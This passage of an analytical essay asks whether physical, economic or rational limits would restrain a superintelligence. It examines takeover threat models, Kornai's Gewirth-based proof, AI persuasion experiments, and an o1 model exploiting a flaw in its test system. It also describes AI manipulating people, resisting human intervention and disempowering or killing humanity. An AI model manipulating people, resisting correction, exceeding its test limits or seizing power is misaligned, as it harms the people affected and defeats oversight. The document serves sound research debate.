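Someone who can act on a chaotic system can steer it. One reader used the post's example of pinball, where nobody can predict the ball's path far ahead but an expert keeps it where the flippers can control it. In the weather example, if someone could measure the system every day and push it back on course, the error would grow for only a day at a time and never get much larger than twice the error in their measurements. The pushes could be small, because small causes have large effects in a chaotic system.

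But steering works only while it continues, so an AI that lost contact with the system would soon lose control of it. Another reader added that other people may be steering too, and can undo the AI's pushes if they check and correct the system more often than the AI does.

Chaos could also protect people from manipulation. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, although they say nobody yet knows how much it affects the brain as a whole. If behaviour is unpredictable in this way, an AI could not rely on one carefully chosen sentence to have the intended effect a year later, and would have to keep talking to the person. One reader objected that people are easy to manipulate and that many humans are already very good at it. Another found the idea mildly reassuring, because if the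 influence wears off without constant effort, a retreat in the countryside might free someone from it.

### Bottlenecks in the economy

A superintelligence might know exactly what to do and still have to wait for experiments, building materials, electricity or planning permission. The Gradient illustrates this with an economy that produces only articles and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size.

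Suppose people want one building for every article, and writing and building each take up half of all working time. Once writing is 100 times faster, an article and a building together take 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of the time they used to, so the economy can produce 1 ÷ 0.505, or about 1.98, times as much. If writing took no time at all, output would only double, because the buildings would take as long as before.

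Slow physical steps can limit how much AI speeds up research. If a project involves reading papers and moving fluids between test tubes, an AI that reads instantly still has to wait for the fluids to be moved. Some growth models predict that economic growth would keep accelerating if AI automated every step of innovation, but might not accelerate at all if even one essential step remained unautomated. The Gradient notes that none of the great past inventions, from the steam engine to the internet, raised long-run growth per person in the world's richest economy above 3 per cent a year.

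Many bottlenecks are physical. Housing, energy, transport and healthcare make up over a third of the American economy, and all depend on slow physical processes. Others are political. Engineers have known for decades how to run London Underground trains with little or no help from drivers, but the trains still have drivers. In the 1950s people hoped nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter", but its share of the world's energy has not grown since the 1990s. The total energy and computing power that any civilisation could have is also limited, but *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) collects estimates in which growth at current rates would take centuries to reach that limit.

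One reply is that a superintelligence would work on the bottlenecks themselves. It could design robots that build houses, or simulations that replace some experiments. In the example above, the half of the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the gain. If AI instead made 99 per cent of the work 100 times faster, output would rise about 50-fold.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world over decades, through the same stages as earlier technologies, and that people can and should stay in control of it. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal technologies.

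Someone has to invent a method and turn it into a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Each of these stages can go only so fast. Electric generators brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they organised and trained their workers. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and learning, but this took over two decades because a car's mistakes on a real road can kill someone.

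A hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why people are right to be slow to adopt AI. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet recognized the sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that power, the ability to change the world, has to increase with them. They also think people using AI will be about as capable as AI alone at most tasks, except in cases such as chess, where the machine's speed leaves the human with nothing to add. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests,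 because humans are already close to the limit in both.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that there is no reason evolution would have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, and that a trained team with fairly simple software can learn almost all there is to learn from the available data. They also argued that an AI that improves its own design would still face the limits they describe, because many of them lie outside the AI.

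Their position has since become more conditional. In a lecture in July 2026, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that improve themselves, though this didn't worry him much. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will study how to remove some of the bottlenecks. One question is whether regulators could make clinical trials faster, since trials will still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery. Such bottlenecks are much weaker bounds than chaos, because governments can change them.

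*AI is not normal technology* (2026) raises a different objection. AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that doesn't mean they will keep resembling those of earlier technologies.

There are two further problems with using these arguments to show that the future can be only so good or bad. First, most of them are about speed. A 40-year delay in curing ageing would be a tragedy for the people who die waiting, but it would make little difference to the value of a future that could last millions of years. A delay may matter more for preventing harm, because it gives people time to notice what is going wrong.

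Bottlenecks may also hold back good outcomes more than bad ones. A new medicine has to be discovered, tested, approved, manufactured and prescribed, and failure at any stage stops it from helping anyone. Someone who wants to release a dangerous virus also has to get several things right, but they don't need a regulator's approval or a change in the public's habits. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although it is one of the more likely routes to a very bad outcome. So their argument gives more reason to doubt that utopia will come soon than to doubt that disaster could.

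### Persuasion and diagnosis in 2026

Two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether humans are already near the limit of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change strangers' minds about British political issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points on average, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

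The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote about 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited its messages to the length of a person's, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion depended strongly on how many checkable claims a conversation contained, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The AI could use more facts, so it didn't need to solve Wojtowicz's problem of finding the ideal selection.

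In a separate test, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 payment to charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised donations by about 21p and the fundraisers by about 7p. This makes it hard to maintain that skilled humans are near the limit of persuasion in general, at least in writing. It doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because they had already said of an earlier experiment that people often give to charity voluntarily, so a donation isn't clearly against the giver's interests.

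The other experiment tested persuasion on people who had not agreed to a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally over eight weeks. This moved support for one such policy by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. A single, openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved support in another group by 21 points.

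The covert chatbot mostly failed because it had so few chances to persuade anyone. After five weeks, only a third of the people it was meant to persuade had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40 per cent still never had one. The two experiments are consistent because AI is very good at persuading people who are willing to listen but can't make them listen. The effects of a single conversation also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

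A superintelligence would have more options than a single chatbot instructed to be discreet. It could start conversations, reach people through many accounts at once, or create news that gets people talking about its chosen subject. It could also concentrate on the few people whose decisions matter most. The limited number of opportunities makes it hard to change a whole country's opinions, but is less of an obstacle to persuading a minister who already asks an AI for advice every day.

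In medicine, too, AI has passed a level that people might have taken for a limit. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared the company's diagnostic system with a group of general physicians on simulated cases, in which both could ask questions and order tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from a leading medical journal, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, correctly diagnosed 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the fair comparison is with physicians who use AI. Good results in testing also may not hold up in a hospital, as the sepsis tool showed, and a correct diagnosis can't cure a disease that has no treatment.

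### Whether AI is speeding up research

If AI could take over AI research, it might improve quickly enough to get around many of these bottlenecks. The leading companies' reports differ on how close this is. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

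Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. But a month later one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Kapoor and colleagues, however, found that when AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research from start to finish, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

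These reports conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Anthropic also told investors that each of its engineers now contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Infobae. But if writing code used to take half of a researcher's time, making it 45 times faster would only about double the research they could do, for the same reason that faster writing only doubled the economy of articles and buildings.

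By the same arithmetic, a small speed-up should give little comfort. If AI does half of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes twice as fast. At 90 per cent, research goes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes when people have almost nothing left to do, so steady progress in 2026 is weak evidence about what will happen if AI learns to do the remaining tasks.

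## The view that reason itself would restrain a superintelligence

A superintelligence might be able to destroy humanity but choose not to. Kornai hopes to prove that any superintelligence that acts for purposes and can reason about its actions would have to make this choice. The proof would rest on a 1978 argument by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth that anyone who acts contradicts themselves if they deny other agents' rights to freedom and well-being.

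### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth doesn't assume that the agent has any moral beliefs. He begins with what someone must think simply because they are doing something for a purpose. In the first person, the argument goes like this:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I therefore think the purpose is good, at least in the sense that it is worth achieving.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
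4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to take them away.
6. My only ground for this claim is that I am an agent with purposes. Every other such agent has the same ground, so I must accept that every agent has the right.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* uses a burglar to show how little the second step assumes. Burglars think that stealing is worth doing, whatever they think of its morality. They can't steal if they are starving or seriously ill, so they must object to anyone who would leave them in that state. If Gewirth is right, they must, to be consistent, accept the same objection from householders. Freedom here means controlling one's own behaviour by unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health, food and not being a victim of theft.

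Gewirth called the resulting rule the principle of generic consistency. It requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of everyone their actions affect, as well as their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument shows that every rational agent must hold that agents have these rights, but not that they actually have them. That would be enough for Kornai's purpose, because people's safety depends on what the AI accepts and acts on.

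### From my rights to everyone's

Critics have mostly attacked the last step. In a game of chess, I can see that my opponent has the same reason to try to win as I do, but it doesn't follow that I have any reason to help them win. Similarly, an AI could accept that people need their freedom as much as it needs its own, and still see no reason to let them keep it.

The legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, who has defended Gewirth's argument for decades, separates two ways of generalising from one agent, Agnes, to another, Brian, in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*. On the weaker reading, each agent must defend their own freedom and well-being. On the stronger reading, Agnes must also treat Brian's commitment as a demand on her. Only the stronger reading leads to morality, and Beyleveld lists it among the conditions the argument needs. He defends it by saying that Agnes's claim on Brian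 follows solely from her being an agent, which is equally true of him. A critic can answer that it follows from the purposes at stake being hers. *Reason and Morality* (1980), a dissertation that shares its title with Gewirth's book, argues that this step depends on a controversial understanding of what reasons for action are.

A superintelligence might also say that it has rights because it is superintelligent, a reason that wouldn't apply to people. Gewirth has a fairly good answer, which is that if the AI became less intelligent but still had purposes, it would still need freedom and well-being, so it would have to claim the same rights without appealing to its intelligence.

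The fifth step is also open to doubt. According to Beyleveld, the philosopher Kai Nielsen accused Gewirth of confusing two senses of "must". If I must have petrol to drive to Leeds, that doesn't mean anyone ought to give me some. Gewirth replies that if I didn't claim a right to my freedom, I would be accepting that others may take it away. But an agent can resist without having any opinion about what others ought to do, as a lion does when it guards its kill. Claiming rights is most useful to those who can't protect themselves, and a superintelligence might not need to do it.

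Kornai quotes a more general criticism from the philosopher E. J. Bond, who complains that on Gewirth's view "moral evil is reduced to logical error". Kornai accepts the description, because if wickedness is a kind of incompetence, more competent AIs will restrain less competent ones. He also quotes Nielsen's remark that the thesis "just has to be wrong" and that the task is to find the mistake. The remark shows how implausible many philosophers find the thesis, though it doesn't refute it. Kornai responds that critics should keep looking for holes, and that a formal proof should replace the philosophical debate.

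### Why a proof and not a cage or a moral code

Kornai doubts that anyone could build a reliable enough physical safeguard. His standard is that an AI should be no more dangerous than nature already is. There have been five great mass extinctions in the past half billion years, or about one every 10⁸ years. He assumes that an AI performs at most 10⁵⁶ logical operations a year and that a single faulty one could push the wrong button. In 10⁸ years it would perform 10⁶⁴ operations, which is where his limit of one error in 10⁶⁴ comes from. The best measurements in physics are accurate to only about one part in 10¹², so he concludes that only mathematics can give the guarantee. (A processor that performs one operation in every Planck time would actually perform only about 6 × 10⁵⁰ a year. That would make the limit about one in 10⁵⁹, which is hardly easier to achieve.)

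However, a safeguard can be reliable even if nobody has measured it to 12 decimal places, and safeguards can back each other up. If eight independent safeguards each fail once in 10⁸ attempts, all eight will fail together only once in 10⁶⁴. But safeguards against an intelligent agent may not be independent, because the agent can look for one flaw that defeats them all. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) similarly distrust constraints that people impose from outside, because an agent gets better at avoiding them as it improves. They want safety to depend on something that grows stronger as the agent improves, and they think reasoning does.

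They also reject the idea of giving AI a list of human values. People disagree about values, and the values they share may not suit an AI. For example, rules against killing assume that the dead can't come back, but an AI may be able to restart from a copy. A moral code could also go badly wrong if an AI took it seriously. Kornai imagines AIs that decide, on moral grounds, to remove all of humanity except one "Noah" family and start again.

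Kornai wants only a minimal ethics, close to the old medical rule of doing no harm, but he wants it to be as certain as the theorem that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass. The rule would then apply whatever the AI's goals were. He says that if Gewirth's argument is free of errors, it will "trump" the orthogonality thesis for every AI that reasons well enough to understand the argument. Such an AI could still spend its life counting the sand on Boracay, but it could not clear the people off the island to make counting easier without contradicting itself.

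The comparison with geometry has a serious weakness. Nobody can square the circle, whether or not they believe the theorem, but people violate each other's rights every day. A proof of Gewirth's principle would show that such behaviour is inconsistent, but would not make it impossible.

### Ways around a valid proof

Kornai admits that even a flawless proof might not protect people. An AI might accept that all purposive agents have rights but not recognise humans as purposive agents. People do the same with animals. Few of us hesitate to poison termites, and anyone who believes the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory may see no freedom in goldfish to respect. Kornai suggests building the ability to recognise agents so deeply into an AI that removing it would cause the AI great loss. He notes that about 13 per cent of one area of the monkey brain seems to respond to the actions of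 others. He would also like to prove that any agent ought to give itself this ability, but doesn't know how.

Beyleveld argues that Agnes must, as a precaution, treat Brian as an agent, even though she can only be certain that he behaves like one. In the talk slides *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai (2025) instead says that agents are easy to detect because they have to declare themselves. An AI would submit itself to the principle by declaring that it can set its own goals. People could make such a declaration too, but an AI might take no more notice of it than we take of a recorded message. An AI that wanted to escape the principle could also keep quiet.

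An AI could also understand the argument, accept it and still act against it. Humans often live with contradictions, and Kornai gives the example of eating cheesecake while thinking "I know I shouldn't, but". The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that philosophers can offer only rational reasons for being rational, which won't persuade someone who doesn't mind being called irrational. Kornai expects advanced AIs to have conflicting drives too, and considers self-deception a real danger.

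The third way around this restraint is delegation, since an AI that respects people's rights might build or release a simpler one that doesn't. Kornai compares the simpler machine to Attila the Hun, who was highly capable but would have had trouble following Gewirth's argument. Kornai says the maker is entirely responsible for such a machine, but blaming the maker afterwards would not help the victims.

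As a remedy, he suggests a second theorem, which he hasn't proved and calls speculative. It would show that no system of reasoning can prove more than its rivals unless it also proves Gewirth's principle. AIs that reject the principle would then be worse at reasoning, and the AIs that accept it would outcompete and restrain them. But an AI that can prove the principle might still not obey it. It could use the stronger system to design better weapons and ignore the principle.

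### The computer-checked version

Kornai uses a hypothetical bet to show how little people trust long proofs. A superior intelligence offers the bet on a mathematical proof of about 20,000 pages. Anyone who accepts gets $100 if the proof is free of errors and dies if it isn't. Kornai expects few people to accept. Gewirth's argument takes up 380 pages of ordinary English, and even Beyleveld's outline of it takes 60, so Kornai called for a version that a computer could check.

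The logicians Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, translated Gewirth's argument into Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. At first they proved that each agent must accept the sentence "I have a right to my freedom and well-being". In April 2019 they added a proof that each agent must accept that every agent has this right. An ordinary laptop can check the proof in less than a second.

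However, the proof needed more assumptions than Gewirth had stated. *Theory GewirthArgument*, the annotated file that contains it, explains where they come from. The main ones, put into ordinary English, are:

| Assumption | Origin |
|---|---|
| An agent that acts on a purpose regards it as good | Gewirth |
| Whatever an agent needs for a good purpose is also good for that agent | Gewirth |
| Every agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Gewirth |
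| Being an agent is an essential property of whoever has it | Added |
| If something is possible and is necessarily good for an agent, it ought to come about | Added |
| If something ought to come about, it also ought to be possible | Added |
| Someone is interfering with a state of affairs exactly when that state is not possible | Added |

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that what is necessarily good for an agent ought to come about. The obligation isn't limited to the agent who benefits. If Brian's freedom is necessarily good for Brian, then it ought to come about from Agnes's point of view as well. Gewirth's critics deny something very close to this. They accept that Brian's needs give Brian a reason to act, but not that they put Agnes under any obligation. So the formal proof doesn't settle the dispute about the last step, because a critic can reject the assumption without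 contradiction. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe it as the weakest premise they could find that makes the argument work.

Other assumptions are questionable too. The one about interference, read literally, implies that if a landslide makes it impossible for you to be free, some agent must be interfering with you. The claim that being an agent is an essential property guarantees only that if you are an agent from your own point of view, you are one from everyone else's. It doesn't give an AI any way to tell which things around it are agents.

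The computer also searched for an imaginary world in which all the assumptions hold, and found one with a single individual and two possible situations. This shows that the assumptions don't contradict each other, but not that they are true. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) say they used Gewirth's theory as an example to show that computers can handle complicated ethical theories, and were not trying to defend it. They call their work a first step towards assessing Kornai's claim, and planned to build the theory into virtual agents and study the agents' behaviour.

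### Theorem provers in a sandbox

*Safety without alignment* describes how researchers might move from a checked proof to an AI that obeys it. The AI would live in a sandbox, a closed environment where it could only prove theorems, so it couldn't manufacture anything. It would work through four series of problems: understanding formulas, solving mathematical problems written in English, proving theorems, and reasoning about moral questions. The long-term goal is a system that finds Gewirth's principle too compelling to depart from.

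Kornai and colleagues leave open whether reasoning or drives should win when the two conflict in an AI. The problem comes from the philosopher David Hume, who wrote that reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions. The AI that Kornai's group describes would have a reasoning system that proves theorems. It would also have something like passions, in the form of quantities that it tries to increase or reduce, such as a pain signal when a voltage goes out of range. People can't kill themselves by holding their breath, because a lower part of the brain takes over. Kornai's bound would work only if the reverse were true in the AI and the proof overruled the drives. His group proposes to try different designs and see which works best, and says that much of what it describes is still a research plan.

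AI has become much better at proving theorems since then and has helped settle famous open problems in mathematics, but we can learn little from this about whether reasoning makes AI safer. A system that can only prove theorems has no opportunity to harm anyone, so its good behaviour in the sandbox is weak evidence that it would restrain itself elsewhere. At most, that behaviour could show that an AI can derive the principle and apply it to examples, which it could do without caring about the principle.

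### Knowing what is right without caring

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung accepts that a superintelligence may be better than any human at moral reasoning and might write excellent ethics papers. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to act on the papers' conclusions. It also has a motive not to change its goal, since that would probably lead to fewer paperclips. Dung thinks this possibility undermines the idea that intelligence leads to good behaviour.

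Some philosophers accept internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate by their nature, so that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must feel some pull towards doing it. If internalism is true, and there are moral facts that a superintelligence would discover, it seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Both internalism and the existence of moral facts have substantial support among specialists in the foundations of ethics. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards the view that there are moral facts, and about 41 per cent internalism, slightly fewer than the 45 per cent who favoured the opposite of internalism.

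Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't predict how anyone will behave. A strict internalist can accept that a professor of ethics might give perfect advice and be completely unmoved by it, but would deny that the professor sincerely judges that they ought to follow it. The internalist would have to say the same of a superintelligence that remarked that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but this would make it no less dangerous. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or rational in practice, and that other motives can outweigh them.

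A defender of Gewirth could object that his argument starts from the agent's own purposes, which supply the motivation. But those purposes motivate the AI to protect its own freedom. To be motivated to protect anyone else's, it must also care about being consistent. Consistency is useful to an AI built to make paperclips when a mistake would mean fewer paperclips, but contradicting itself about other agents' rights might not reduce the number it makes.

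Current methods of training AI give some support to Dung's view. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended, which shows that a highly skilled system can pursue a pointless goal. Dung leaves open whether a superintelligence's much broader abilities could develop whatever the reward. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to understand the world may depend on each other. If so, intelligent systems would tend to be moral, though this would not be guaranteed.

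In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways greater intelligence might lead an AI to treat people well: the AI might benefit from doing so, have a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each is either insufficient or unlikely unless developers deliberately design for it.

### What kind of bound this would be

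Kornai's proposal gives at best a conditional bound, which holds only if Gewirth's argument is sound and a superintelligence recognises people as agents, acts on the conclusion and does not delegate the work to something less scrupulous. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument is sound, and an even chance that each of the other three conditions holds if the ones before it do. The chance that all four hold is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent. You might put the numbers much higher, but no plausible estimate comes near one error in 10⁶⁴. The proposal is still a research programme, and its one completed part is a valid derivation from disputed assumptions.

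Even if every condition held, the bound would permit a lot of harm. Kornai says it could not rule out damage on the scale that an exceptional human, such as a new dictator, can cause. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes. The inventor of freon, a refrigerant gas, could not have foreseen all its consequences, and a superintelligence that respected everyone's rights might release something far worse. Creatures that can suffer but can't act purposefully might get little or no protection.

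Disempowerment might be compatible with the principle too. Gewirth thought his principle justified democracy and a duty to help people in need, but the computer-checked proof covers only a right not to suffer interference. A superintelligence could arguably respect that right and still make every important decision about the future.

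## The view that humans would be too insignificant to destroy

A superintelligence that rejected Gewirth's argument might still leave people alone because they weren't worth the trouble of destroying. People who hope for this often confuse three claims: that humans would be too unimportant to attack, that they would be too unimportant to protect, and that they would be easy to spare. All three could be true at once. For example, few people have anything against hedgehogs, but few check for them before lighting a bonfire. Checking would take only a minute, so a hedgehog's survival depends on whether anyone cares enough to do it.

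### The case from ecology

Powerful animals rarely set out to exterminate weaker ones. Species with different goals often settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among their young, which would be easy prey. The wolves leave the young alone, probably because the monkeys help them find rodents, and the monkeys may get protection from other predators in return. Humans could wipe out bees but have good reason to protect them, since they pollinate crops. A diver who meets a jellyfish usually swims away, and most people don't think about plankton.

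A superintelligence would be far more powerful than any animal, but that alone may not make it more likely to exterminate humans. Greater power makes it easier to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them. An AI that needed electricity could seize the power grid, or it could invent a better generator and avoid a fight. Fighting is damaging even for the stronger side, since desperate people can do a lot of harm.

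However, the species around us today are the ones that have survived so far, so they make living alongside a more powerful species look safer than it is. People have destroyed many rainforest species out of indifference rather than hostility, by clearing land. Greater power makes such harm more likely, because the side effects of an activity grow with its scale while the victims' ability to withstand them does not.

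Humans and AI may also find it harder to avoid a fight than divers and jellyfish do. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) argues that AI with broadly human abilities would find it hard to bargain with people, because neither side could easily judge the other's strength and an AI that was rapidly gaining power could not credibly promise to keep today's bargain next year.

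### Death as a side effect

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, expects that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill everyone in the course of using matter and energy for something else. By his rough estimate, burning a square metre of living things releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, so burning all life on Earth would yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. An indifferent AI would still take that energy as long as collecting it used less than it yielded. It could use this energy as well as the much larger supply from the Sun.

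Soares also argues that people would pose a threat to a superintelligence, because a humanity that had just built one could build another, which might compete with the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all forever. The AI would not need to hate people to do this. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI could resist human intervention simply because an interruption would stop it from finishing a task.

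The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, thinks a very powerful AI could protect itself from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another reader estimated that assigning several superintelligent police officers to every human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive. If they are right, humans threaten an AI most early on, when it is only just strong enough to win. At that stage humans are not insignificant, and killing them may be the easiest way for the AI to stay in power.

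### Ants, cows and horses

One reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't talk to them. If they could, they might pay ants to inspect the insides of pipes. An AI could talk to people, so humans have better prospects as trading partners than ants do. But being unimportant offers little protection. Builders, for example, will pour concrete over a nest even though they have nothing against the ants.

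Cows survive in large numbers because people want beef and milk. Soares replies that people don't yet know how to turn the matter in a cow into something more useful to them, and that the number of cows may collapse once laboratories can grow meat cheaply. A superintelligence might be able to build a better worker or trading partner from the matter in people.

The horse is the most informative of the three, because people stopped needing it. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. If human work becomes worthless to an AI, people may similarly need the AI to like them, and Soares doesn't think anyone knows how to ensure that.

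### What it would cost to spare Earth

Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth habitable, it would have to leave a gap for the sunlight that now reaches us. Earth catches sunlight over a disc of area πR², where R is Earth's radius (6,371 km). At Earth's distance from the Sun, d (150 million km), the Sun's light is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore R²/4d², or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

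Earth orbits the Sun, so the collectors would have to keep opening a gap in the right place. A permanent gap along the whole orbit would be roughly 90,000 times larger, but would still let through only about four parts in 100,000 of the Sun's light.

The AI might also have a use for the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and that a computer's mass and energy limit how fast it can calculate. An AI that took the Sun apart could still light Earth artificially, using the tiny share of the Sun's output that Earth receives now, but it would have to make the effort to do so.

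An AI that spared humans might lose more from delay than from lost sunlight. Christiano thinks rapid industrial growth is more likely to make Earth uninhabitable than a Dyson sphere is. He guesses that keeping the planet liveable would slow an AI down by about a month. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects a delay of less than a month. Suppose the resources an AI could reach in space shrank steadily to nothing over ten billion years, or 120 billion months. By waiting one month, the AI would lose one part in 120 billion of those resources.

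Saving people without saving Earth would take even fewer resources. An AI might boil the oceans but keep humans in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which Greenblatt thinks might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion need 800 gigawatts, about a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food wastes most of the light, but even if only 1 per cent of it ended up as usable food, people would need less than a 2,000th of that sunlight.

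### An agent with no concern at all

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing Earth, but denies that this would save anyone. He compares Earth's share of sunlight to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but he would do it only if he wanted to. Even if he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about two billion purchases, and there are far more than two billion things he could buy.

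This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the size of the solar system makes people safe. If an AI has no concern for humans, it has a reason to let them die whenever keeping them alive would hinder its goals even slightly, and it has no competing reason to keep them alive.

An AI might be easygoing and stop once it had enough, but Yudkowsky argues that if OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training AI to solve harder problems makes it more persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a piece of software that had failed to start. It found a flaw in the test system and used it to start a new copy of the software and get the answer. This shows persistence at a set task, but it doesn't show that the model would try to gain as many resources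 as possible. If there were many AI systems, though, a single one that did so would be enough to endanger humanity, unless the others stopped it.

### Slight kindness

The case for survival is much stronger if an AI cares about people even a little. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on goals such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed, and they care a little about weaker creatures.

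But an AI that cared slightly about people might not give up even a tiny share of its resources to spare them. If it could reach 20 billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be 20 galaxies, or about two trillion stars, which is 250 stars for each of eight billion people. Suppose sparing people required giving up that much. An AI that valued every additional star equally would do it only if it cared about each person more than about whatever it could do with 250 stars, and that may not be slight concern. If sparing people required only a trillionth of its resources, it would need to value each person at only a quarter of a star. An AI that gained less and less from each extra galaxy would also lose little by giving up 20 of them.

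Soares raises a different objection in *Niceness is unnatural*. He argues that human kindness depends on many details of how our minds work, and that a very different mind would differ in those details, so it might not have anything we would recognise as kindness. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but expects it to prefer an improved imitation to actual humans, much as people who love nature might redesign it to remove parasites.

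*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives examples of how an AI's slight concern for humans could go wrong. An AI that wanted to give people what they want might grant every wish, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might enforce the moral values of the 2020s forever. Or it might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth.

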